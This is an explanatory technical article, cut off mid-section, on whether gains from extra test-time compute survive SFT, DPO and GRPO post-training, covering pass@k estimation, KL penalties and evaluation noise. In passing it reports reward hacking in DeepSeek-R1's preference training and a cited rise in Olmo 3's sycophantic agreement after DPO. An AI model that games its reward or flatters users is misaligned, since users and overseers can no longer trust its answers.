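# Whether the gains from extra inference compute survive supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO

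## Extra inference compute and the three training methods

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while it answers a question. Models often answer mathematics, programming and science questions more accurately when they use more of it. Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, before releasing it. Three methods for this post-training are common in published recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer; and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that trains on the model's own scored attempts. The question is whether a model gains as much from extra test-time compute after such training as it did before.

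The idea of using extra compute at test time to improve accuracy is older than current reasoning models. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) traces it through step-by-step prompting in 2022 and work on repeated sampling in 2024, which found that the chance of at least one correct answer often rises with the logarithm of the compute. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, made long reasoning at test time famous.

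### Three ways to spend compute on one question

In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. An ordinary model lists the eight primes and gives 77. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called the chain of thought. It checks the numbers one at a time (4 is 2 × 2, so it is not prime) and keeps a running total (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, and so on) before it answers. Models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and hard problems can take thousands of tokens. Each token requires another run through the network, so a longer chain of thought uses more compute. Using extra compute this way is called sequential scaling, because each step can build on the steps before it.

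Parallel scaling puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Suppose three of five answers are 77, one is 78 because the model counted 1 as a prime, and one is 75 because it left out 2. A majority vote returns 77. In best-of-N, the other common method, a reward model or a checker scores the answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues split the success of parallel scaling into coverage, the likelihood that at least one answer is right, and the quality of the method that picks the final answer. Both suffer if the samples are all alike, since five answers of 78 are no more useful than one.

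The remaining way leaves no text behind. A looped model applies the same layers repeatedly, and a user can run it for more passes before it produces each token. (The survey's "internal scaling" is something else: a model that has learned to set the length of its own reasoning, which is still a longer chain of thought.)

### Supervised fine-tuning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes the three training methods in a common notation. With $x$ for a question and $y$ for an answer, SFT maximises

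$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $D$ for the dataset of example answers, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over $D$ and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives token $y_t$ after the question and the answer's earlier tokens. Each training step takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to make each answer token in the batch more probable. All tokens within an answer count equally. The objective includes no wrong answers and none of the model's own attempts.

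The effect on reasoning therefore depends on the examples. The same formula pushes a model towards long chains of thought if the examples are long worked solutions, and towards short ones if they are short replies. Imitating a strong model doesn't always help either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning that performed worse after more SFT on reasoning text from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model.

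### DPO and the KL penalty

Preference training begins with a different goal, which is to raise a reward $r(x,y)$ without letting the model wander far from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over answers sampled from the current model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves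 it less free to increase reward.

This penalty matters especially for parallel scaling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for having it. It keeps the model among the kinds of answer that the reward model can judge accurately, and it preserves variety by preventing the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The effect on variety can be seen in the exact solution of the objective, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If one answer has a reward 1 higher than another, then at $\beta=1$ the odds between them shift by a factor of about 2.7. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the second answer almost disappears from the samples.

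The usual route to this optimum was to train a separate reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. They turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and put that expression into a standard model of how people choose between two options. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$, which is positive if the answer $y$ has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less so. The result is then a loss that training can minimise directly:

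$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_w)-\beta h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The dataset $D$ now holds triples of a question, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how badly the model currently orders the pair. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the bracket is zero and the weight is 0.5. When the bracket reaches 3, the weight is about 0.05, so the pair barely changes the model.

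The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. It also involves only answers in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit how the probabilities of other answers change, even though the derivation began from a KL penalty.

Training on a comparison between two answers can give a model information that it wouldn't get from imitating the better one. Ettinger and colleagues took the kind of Qwen3 32B text that had stopped helping under SFT and paired it with answers to the same questions from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. The Qwen3 32B text helped again when it was used as the preferred answer in each pair.

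### GRPO

GRPO needs no example answers, only questions and a way to score attempts. In mathematics and code the score is often a verifiable reward, 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 if not. For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than its group:

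$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The objective, again as *DeepSeekMath* gives it, is to maximise

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\Big)\right]$$

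The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Together with the minimum, it removes any gain in the objective from pushing the ratio beyond that range on one batch. Ignoring the safeguards, a training step makes every token of an above-average answer more probable and every token of a below-average answer less probable.

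Take a group of eight in which two answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, with the sum of squares divided by the group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other outcomes give other values:

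| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term can change the weights. The same happens when all eight answers are right. So GRPO learns from questions that the model sometimes solves. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight contain no right answer, and those groups don't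 reward its ability to solve the question.

The KL penalty is often much weaker here than the formula suggests. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient at 0.04. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported using 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues removed both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and saw no instability. Lambert describes a coefficient of zero as the usual choice for single-turn mathematics, although the penalty is coming back in training for long tasks with tools.

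### The order of stages, and two different situations

The common sequence is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 reasoning models and Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, both followed it. The effects of one stage can last through the next. In the same paper, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning.

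Sometimes these methods teach a model to reason at length. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without prior SFT, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not favor longer responses.

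In other cases the model already reasons at length and developers train it for something else, such as helpfulness, safety or style. DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, both to reason and for these other goals. It started with SFT on thousands of examples and a round of GRPO for reasoning. Next came a larger SFT stage, which, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, started again from the base model. The last stage was another round of GRPO, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning. The helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary, while the safety reward also covered the chain of thought. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to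 one language in its chain of thought, which slightly reduced accuracy.

Developers can also deliberately remove long reasoning in later training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes how the Instruct version branches off after the SFT stage that teaches long reasoning, then goes through its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct version answers without a chain of thought because Ettinger and colleagues valued quick replies more than gains from extra inference for this model.

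Most GRPO experiments, like R1-Zero, reward correct answers and examine the effect on reasoning. They bear only indirectly on alignment, meaning training for helpfulness, safety or user preference. The algorithm may be the same, but a reward for correctness reinforces whatever reasoning leads to right answers, while a reward for polite or harmless replies does not. A loss of variety under correctness rewards is therefore a reason to test for the same loss under alignment rewards, but not yet evidence that it occurs.

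### What "survive" can mean

A scaling curve plots accuracy against test-time compute. Post-training can change the curve's level (the accuracy at a given budget), slope (the gain from each increase in budget) and ceiling (the accuracy at which it flattens), and it can affect each one differently. The figures below are invented. They show one model before post-training and three possible outcomes.

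| Accuracy (%) at a budget of | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| After: lower throughout | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| After: better start | 52 | 57 | 62 | 65 | 65 |
| After: early plateau | 40 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The model that is lower throughout is less accurate than the original at every token budget, but it gains just as much from extra tokens. The model with the better start is at least as accurate as the original at every budget and reaches the same maximum accuracy, but it gains only 13 points from the extra tokens, compared with 25 for the original. Testing the early-plateau model only at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens would show no change from the original.

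R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with majority voting, so parallel scaling still worked after GRPO. Without the same comparison on the base model, we can't tell from those two scores whether voting helped more or less than it did before GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* compared its 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Majority voting gave better results after the training, but pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, did not improve.

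## How scaling curves are measured before and after training

Majority voting can improve after training while pass@k stays the same, as happened in DeepSeekMath. If training raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 80% on some problems, voting on them may improve a lot, but pass@64 can barely rise because it was already close to 100%.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent answers is right with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they have to work from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. For each problem they drew $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counted the number $c$ that were correct:

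$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers from the $n$ that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$. Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per problem for values of $k$ up to 100, because drawing only $k$ answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate.

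A simpler method is to replace $p$ with $c/n$ in the first formula. This gives values that are too low on average, and the error can be large on problems the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time and an evaluator draws 64 answers, the true pass@64 is 0.73, but the simpler method averages about 0.56. If there are many such problems and the model can no longer solve them after training, the simpler method understates the drop in pass@64.

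### Choosing one answer

Pass@k is the accuracy of a system that can always recognise a correct answer among $k$ samples. Some systems come close, such as those that run generated programs against a thorough set of tests. Most users have no such checker. Majority voting doesn't need one, but its answers must be easy to compare, as numbers are. Best-of-N needs a checker or reward model at deployment, and its results depend on how good the scores are.

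Whether extra samples help can depend on how the final answer is chosen. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 80 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model, on each of 120 competition problems. A single answer was right 75.6% of the time, and at least one of the 80 was right on 91.7% of problems (pass@80). Voting reached only 78.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest average token log-probability gave 65.8%, which is worse than drawing a single answer. In earlier work by Chen and colleagues on a code model, the same rule raised the share of problems solved from 37.7% to 44.5%. Using the unit tests as the checker found a correct program for 77.5% of those problems.

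A comparison of best-of-N before and after training should use the same scorer both times. This is impossible when the score is the model's own log-probability, because training changes the scorer along with the answers.

### A worked crossover

Suppose that, before training, a model solves half the problems with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

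| Pass@k at k = | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.260 | 0.395 | 0.467 | 0.508 | 0.638 | 0.863 |
| After training | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The model scores far higher at pass@1 after training than before, but far lower at pass@64. The curves cross between $k=3$ and $k=4$. Reporting only one of these two scores would hide either the gain or the loss.

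With voting over many samples, both models would score about 0.5, so neither the loss nor the crossing would be visible. On the easier half, the right answer wins the vote both before and after training, provided the wrong answers are scattered. On the harder half, the right answer appears in only 2% of the original model's samples and some wrong answer will usually be more common, so losing these problems in training matters only to someone with a checker that can pick out the right answer.

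Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured a real pair of curves of this kind. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and drew 256 answers per problem from the original and trained models on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. At 64 answers the trained model was still ahead, by 60.8% to 57.8%, and at 256 it was slightly behind, by 68.3% to 69.1%. That last gap is small beside a standard deviation of 0.7 points across three training runs, although all three ended below the original model. The difference in what sampling added is much clearer: 58.9 points before training and 43.2 after. (At very large $k$ some correct answers may be lucky guesses, a dispute that belongs with the GRPO experiments.)

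### Cutting a chain of thought off and forcing it on

To measure sequential scaling, an evaluator can cut the chain of thought off at a limit, extend it past the point where the model would stop, or leave its length alone and compare long chains with short ones. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used the first two methods on their model s1, which they had fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. They cut a chain off by inserting the marker that ends the model's thinking, which made it answer at once. They extended a chain by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work. The combined results formed a curve that rose to 57% accuracy on AIME 2024.

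Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the two halves of that curve separately. Wu cut off four models' answers at a series of length limits on the same 30 AIME problems. Accuracy rose with the limit in all four models. Two of them were Qwen models that had not been fine-tuned on long reasoning, including the one that s1 started from. Fewer than 10% of answers were longer than the highest limit, so the top of each curve is close to the model's ordinary accuracy. The lower points show how much accuracy the model loses when its answers are cut off.

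Forcing the models on gave much less consistent results. Wu added "Wait" up to seven times to s1's answers, and after the fourth time its accuracy went up and down because the answer to one problem kept changing. In repeated runs with four other models, two additions left one model at 77.8% and raised the others slightly:

| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | No "Wait" | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
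| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

The largest increase, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was three more correct answers in 90 attempts. Between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same after each addition, and DeepSeek-V3 usually repeated its previous response word for word. The evidence is no stronger in Muennighoff and colleagues' own test, where adding "Wait" twice raised s1 from 50.0% to 53.3% on AIME, a difference of one problem, and left it at 93.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

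This makes a rising curve weak evidence that the benefit of longer thinking has survived training. Almost any model that reasons in writing will lose accuracy if stopped early enough, whatever its training. It is more informative to measure the height of the curve, the number of tokens needed to reach it, and any gain beyond the length at which the model would have stopped by itself. Wu also concluded that fine-tuning on long reasoning had no significant effect on scaling behaviour, but the experiment supports this only for whether the curve rises. The slopes aren't comparable because Wu tested s1 at limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens and the smaller Qwen model at limits from 256 to 1,024.

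Wu notes that each point in the well-known plots of R1-Zero's rising accuracy and response length comes from a different version of the model. The plots therefore don't show what any single version would gain from more tokens.

### When the model chooses the length

Letting a model end its own reasoning avoids the damage of interrupting it, but makes the effect of length hard to isolate because models write more on harder problems. For example, a model might solve 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, regardless of how long its chains of thought are. If 80% of its short chains and 20% of its long ones come from easy problems, its short chains will be right 78% of the time and its long ones 42%. Longer thinking looks harmful only because the long chains come mostly from hard problems. Training could also change the apparent effect merely by making the model write less on easy problems.

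In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tried to reduce this confounding by using only problems for which they had both short and long chains. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of short chains and 48% of long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of short chains and 45% of long ones. The models evidently differ, but the method doesn't remove the confounding completely. They pooled the chains within each dataset, so the harder of the remaining problems could still contribute more of the long chains.

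Comparing answers by their natural length can mislead even when the problems are the same at every length. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled s1's answers to all 30 AIME problems until each one fell under a token limit, and accuracy tended to fall as the limit rose from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They suspect that the model often took the right approach from the start in short chains, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Cutting a long chain short wouldn't change how it started. The lowest limit also required an average of 655 attempts per accepted answer, so the short answers took a lot of compute to obtain.

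An evaluator could instead request a length in the prompt, but s1 couldn't reliably keep to a token limit set this way. Post-training may also change how well a model follows such instructions, which would shift the scaling curve even if the model reasoned as well as before at any given length.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both models should get the same problems, the same instructions and the same procedure for reading answers. A base model is harder to grade this way because it may not put its final answer where the grading program can read it. Hariri and colleagues warn that strict answer extraction can count a missing answer as a wrong one. If training then teaches the model only to present its answers properly, its accuracy will still appear to improve. Testing the base model with a second prompt suited to its usual style helps separate real gains in accuracy from changes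 in format.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, matters most for parallel scaling. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied samples help only when there are many of them. Training that makes a model more confident reduces variety much as a lower temperature does, so raising the temperature might recover some of the coverage lost at a shared temperature. Zhou predicts that this won't help once training has pushed the probability of a right answer close to zero, but presents the prediction as untested. The safest way to compare a model before and after training is to report both versions at the same temperature and then each at its best temperature, chosen on a separate set of problems.

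The number of samples is a poor measure of compute if training changes the length of answers. Suppose the model in the worked example wrote 1,000 tokens per answer before training and 4,000 after. With 4,000 tokens, the original model can give four answers and has a pass@4 of 0.508, while the trained model can give one and has a pass@1 of 0.450. With 16,000 tokens, the original model's pass@16 is 0.638 and the trained model's pass@4 is 0.500. The curves no longer cross when compute is measured in tokens, and the trained model is never ahead.

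Agarwal and colleagues distinguish total tokens from sequential tokens, which the system must produce one after another. Sixteen parallel answers of 2,000 tokens use 32,000 tokens in total but take about as long as one answer of 2,000. The total is the right count for measuring compute. When models do different amounts of work per token, as looped models do, evaluators need to count arithmetic operations (FLOPs) instead, and can report the gain per doubling of FLOPs. Hariri and colleagues also count discarded answers and the compute used to run any reward model.

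Both curves should also cover the same range of budgets, because gains usually shrink as the budget grows. In the invented table in the previous section, the original model gained 10 points from its second thousand tokens, but only 1.25 points per thousand between 4,000 and 8,000. Muennighoff and colleagues summarise a curve by its average slope over all pairs of budgets, which would change with the range even if the model stayed the same. An upper limit on tokens can also affect the two models unequally. When Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, 16% of its high-effort answers hit a limit of 81,920 tokens and none of its low-effort answers did. Training that lengthens chains could likewise cause the trained model to hit the limit more often than the original.

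### Headroom

A model with 93% accuracy can gain at most 7 points from extra compute. If training raised its accuracy from 60% to 93%, its scaling curve would almost certainly become flatter, even if extra compute remained just as useful on the problems it still got wrong.

Zhou's results on MATH500 show how strong this effect can be. Going from 1 answer to 256 raised the original model from 34.5% to 96.2% and the trained model from 74.1% to 97.2%. Sampling added 61.7 points before training and 23.1 after, but the trained model had only 25.9 points left to gain. Sampling recovered 94% of the problems the original model missed with one answer, and 89% of those the trained model missed. The same calculation for Omni-MATH gives 66% and 58%. By this measure, sampling still helped less after GRPO on both sets, but the drop is much smaller than it is in raw points. Using shares of errors doesn't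 fully correct the comparison, because the problems a better model still misses tend to be harder.

Problems that are too hard also produce flat curves, since neither model finds a right answer. The most useful problems lie between these extremes, but a problem can look difficult just because the original model was unlucky in the samples used to select it. Its score will then tend to rise on a second test without any training. Zhou avoided this by classifying problems with one set of the original model's answers and measuring pass@k with another.

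### Noise on small test sets

AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each on AIME and two other mathematics sets, and found standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Averaging over several answers per problem reduces this variation, but not always enough. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 may differ.

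Measures that depend on rare successes are even noisier. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) evaluated one model 16 times on AIME 2024, with 8 fresh answers per problem each time. Pass@1 averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and pass@8 averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

A change in slope combines four such measurements, a low-budget and a high-budget score for each model. If a second model's scores were equally noisy, the difference between the two models' gains from pass@1 to pass@8 would have a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 8 points, depending on how strongly each model's two scores are correlated. An evaluation of this size could easily miss a real 5-point drop in the gain from sampling, or show one where none exists.

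Sampling more answers per problem reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of problems. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that repeated answers don't create additional independent problems, so significance tests should treat the problem as the unit. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on AIME-type problems could score 9 points higher or lower on a particular set of 30, depending on which problems it contains. Comparing two models on the same problems removes part of this uncertainty, since a hard set lowers both scores, so *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the standard error of the paired difference. The remaining uncertainty can still be large. In a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a version of s1 trained on 59,000 examples scored 3.3 points higher than s1 on AIME, with a 95% interval from 13.3 points lower to 20.0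 points higher.

Old competition problems may also have been in the training data. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. A model needs little thinking to recall an answer, so contamination can raise scores at low budgets and make the curve look flat. Using newer problems reduces this risk.

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. Zhou's three GRPO runs scored between 24.3% and 26.0% at pass@1 on Omni-MATH. This 1.7-point spread is small compared with the gain of about 15 points, but it is as large as many of the differences researchers report at high $k$. Intervals calculated from one trained model's answers don't include this variation, however many answers and problems the evaluator uses.

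## Theory of why training can flatten the curve

Headroom accounts for some of the flattening after training, but it can't explain why a model would stop finding answers that it used to find by repeated sampling. Theorists have proposed explanations for SFT, preference training, GRPO and best-of-N with a reward model, but they disagree about whether the problem is the training objective or the way training optimises it.

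### Supervised fine-tuning: confidence that sampling doesn't need

Take a training example with one correct answer, to which the model gives probability $p$. The SFT loss on it is $-\log p$. A user who draws $N$ answers and has a checker cares instead about the probability that at least one is right. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, put that probability into the loss, which becomes $-\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$. Its gradient is the gradient of the SFT loss multiplied by

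$$F(N,p)=\frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

This follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $\log(1-(1-p)^N)$ with respect to $p$ is $N(1-p)^{N-1}/(1-(1-p)^N)$, and a small change in $p$ is $p$ times the change in $\log p$. Multiplying the derivative by $p$ gives $F$, the weight an example should get if the user plans to draw $N$ samples. Ordinary SFT gives every example a weight of 1.

| Weight of an example at | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
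|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 (ordinary SFT) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N = 16 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| N = 256 | 0.88 | 0.21 | below 0.000001 | effectively 0 |

At $p=0.5$, sixteen samples contain the right answer 99.998% of the time, so raising $p$ further barely improves pass@16. On a harder problem, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.05 would lift pass@16 from 15% to 56%. Chen and colleagues describe the weight as negligible once $p$ passes $1/N$, which slightly overstates how quickly it falls. With 16 samples, the weight is still 0.59 at $p=1/N$ and drops below 0.01 only at about $p=0.35$.

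Wasted training effort does not necessarily lower pass@N. On a single problem, a higher $p$ means a higher pass@N for every $N$, as Chen and colleagues prove in their first lemma. A drop in pass@N requires a trade-off between problems, as in the earlier worked crossover, where the trained model gained on the easier half and lost the harder half.

A model faces this trade-off on new problems, where it can't know which of its candidate answers is right. Suppose that for some class of problems its first candidate is right 60% of the time and its second 40%. With one sample, it should always give the first. With two, it does best by giving the first with 60% probability and the second with 40% each time, which finds the right answer on 76% of problems instead of 60%. With sixteen, the best split is almost even. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best probability for the top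 candidate in the general case, and both fall as $N$ grows.

SFT on an endless supply of fresh examples would also settle at 60 and 40, because a logarithmic loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. That split would work very well with sixteen samples. The excess confidence must come from repeated passes over a finite dataset with one answer per question, since the loss on those examples keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. More passes over the data should therefore do more damage, but the argument doesn't imply that SFT is harmful in general.

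It is also weaker for worked solutions than for bare answers. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.00004, and $F$ is close to 1 for any ordinary $N$. The relevant probability is then the total for all texts that end in the right answer, which no one can compute exactly. Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling and found a milder loss of coverage when they trained on worked solutions.

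### Preference training: odds raised to a power

Suppose raters compare two answers $y$ and $y'$ many times and prefer $y$ in a share $q$ of the comparisons. In the notation of the DPO loss, let $b=\beta h_\theta(y)-\beta h_\theta(y')$. The average loss on this pair is $-q\log\sigma(b)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-b)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(b)=q$, that is, when $b=\log\left(q/(1-q)\right)$. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives the odds between the two answers after training:

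$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the same result as $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q^{1/\beta}$. It also holds for reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the comparisons. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If the reference model has no preference between the two answers, the results are these:

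| Raters' split | Odds at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 80 to 20 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Only $\beta=1$ reproduces the raters' own split. At $\beta=0.1$, the answer that a fifth of them preferred appears about once in a million samples.

Slocum and colleagues apply this to problem-solving with a geometry example. Suppose 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic geometry, which reasons directly about figures, and 40% use coordinates. They suggest that on a new problem that needs coordinates, the trained model might try synthetic geometry every time and fail. The table shows how much that depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, coordinates still appear in 1.7% of samples, and 41 samples give an even chance of seeing them at least once. At $\beta = 0.01$, they practically never appear.

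The same sharpening can be useful. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer because it is correct, the exponent makes nearly every sample correct. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement among raters is noise, and that sharpening then acts much like a majority vote. Sharpening reduces coverage when raters favour an approach for some other reason, such as familiarity or style, and a problem requires the approach they liked less.

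The derivation also assumes that each pair is compared many times and that training reaches the optimum. If a dataset compares a pair only once, $q$ is 1 for that pair and the loss keeps falling as the odds grow, with no finite optimum. The outcome then depends on when training stops and how the model generalises across pairs. A short run might stay far from one in a million.

Slocum and colleagues trace the exponent to the KL penalty, in which one coefficient controls both variety and closeness to the reference model. They use separate coefficients, $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness, and the optimum becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}q^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ restores odds of 4 to 1 in the 80–20 case for any $\beta$. The problem in the optimum therefore comes from the original objective, since changing the objective is enough to remove it.

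### Best-of-N: the mean and the upper tail

Standard training raises the average score of a model's answers, while best-of-N with a reward model depends on the few best ones. If scores for a question follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

$$\text{mean}+c_N\times\text{spread}$$

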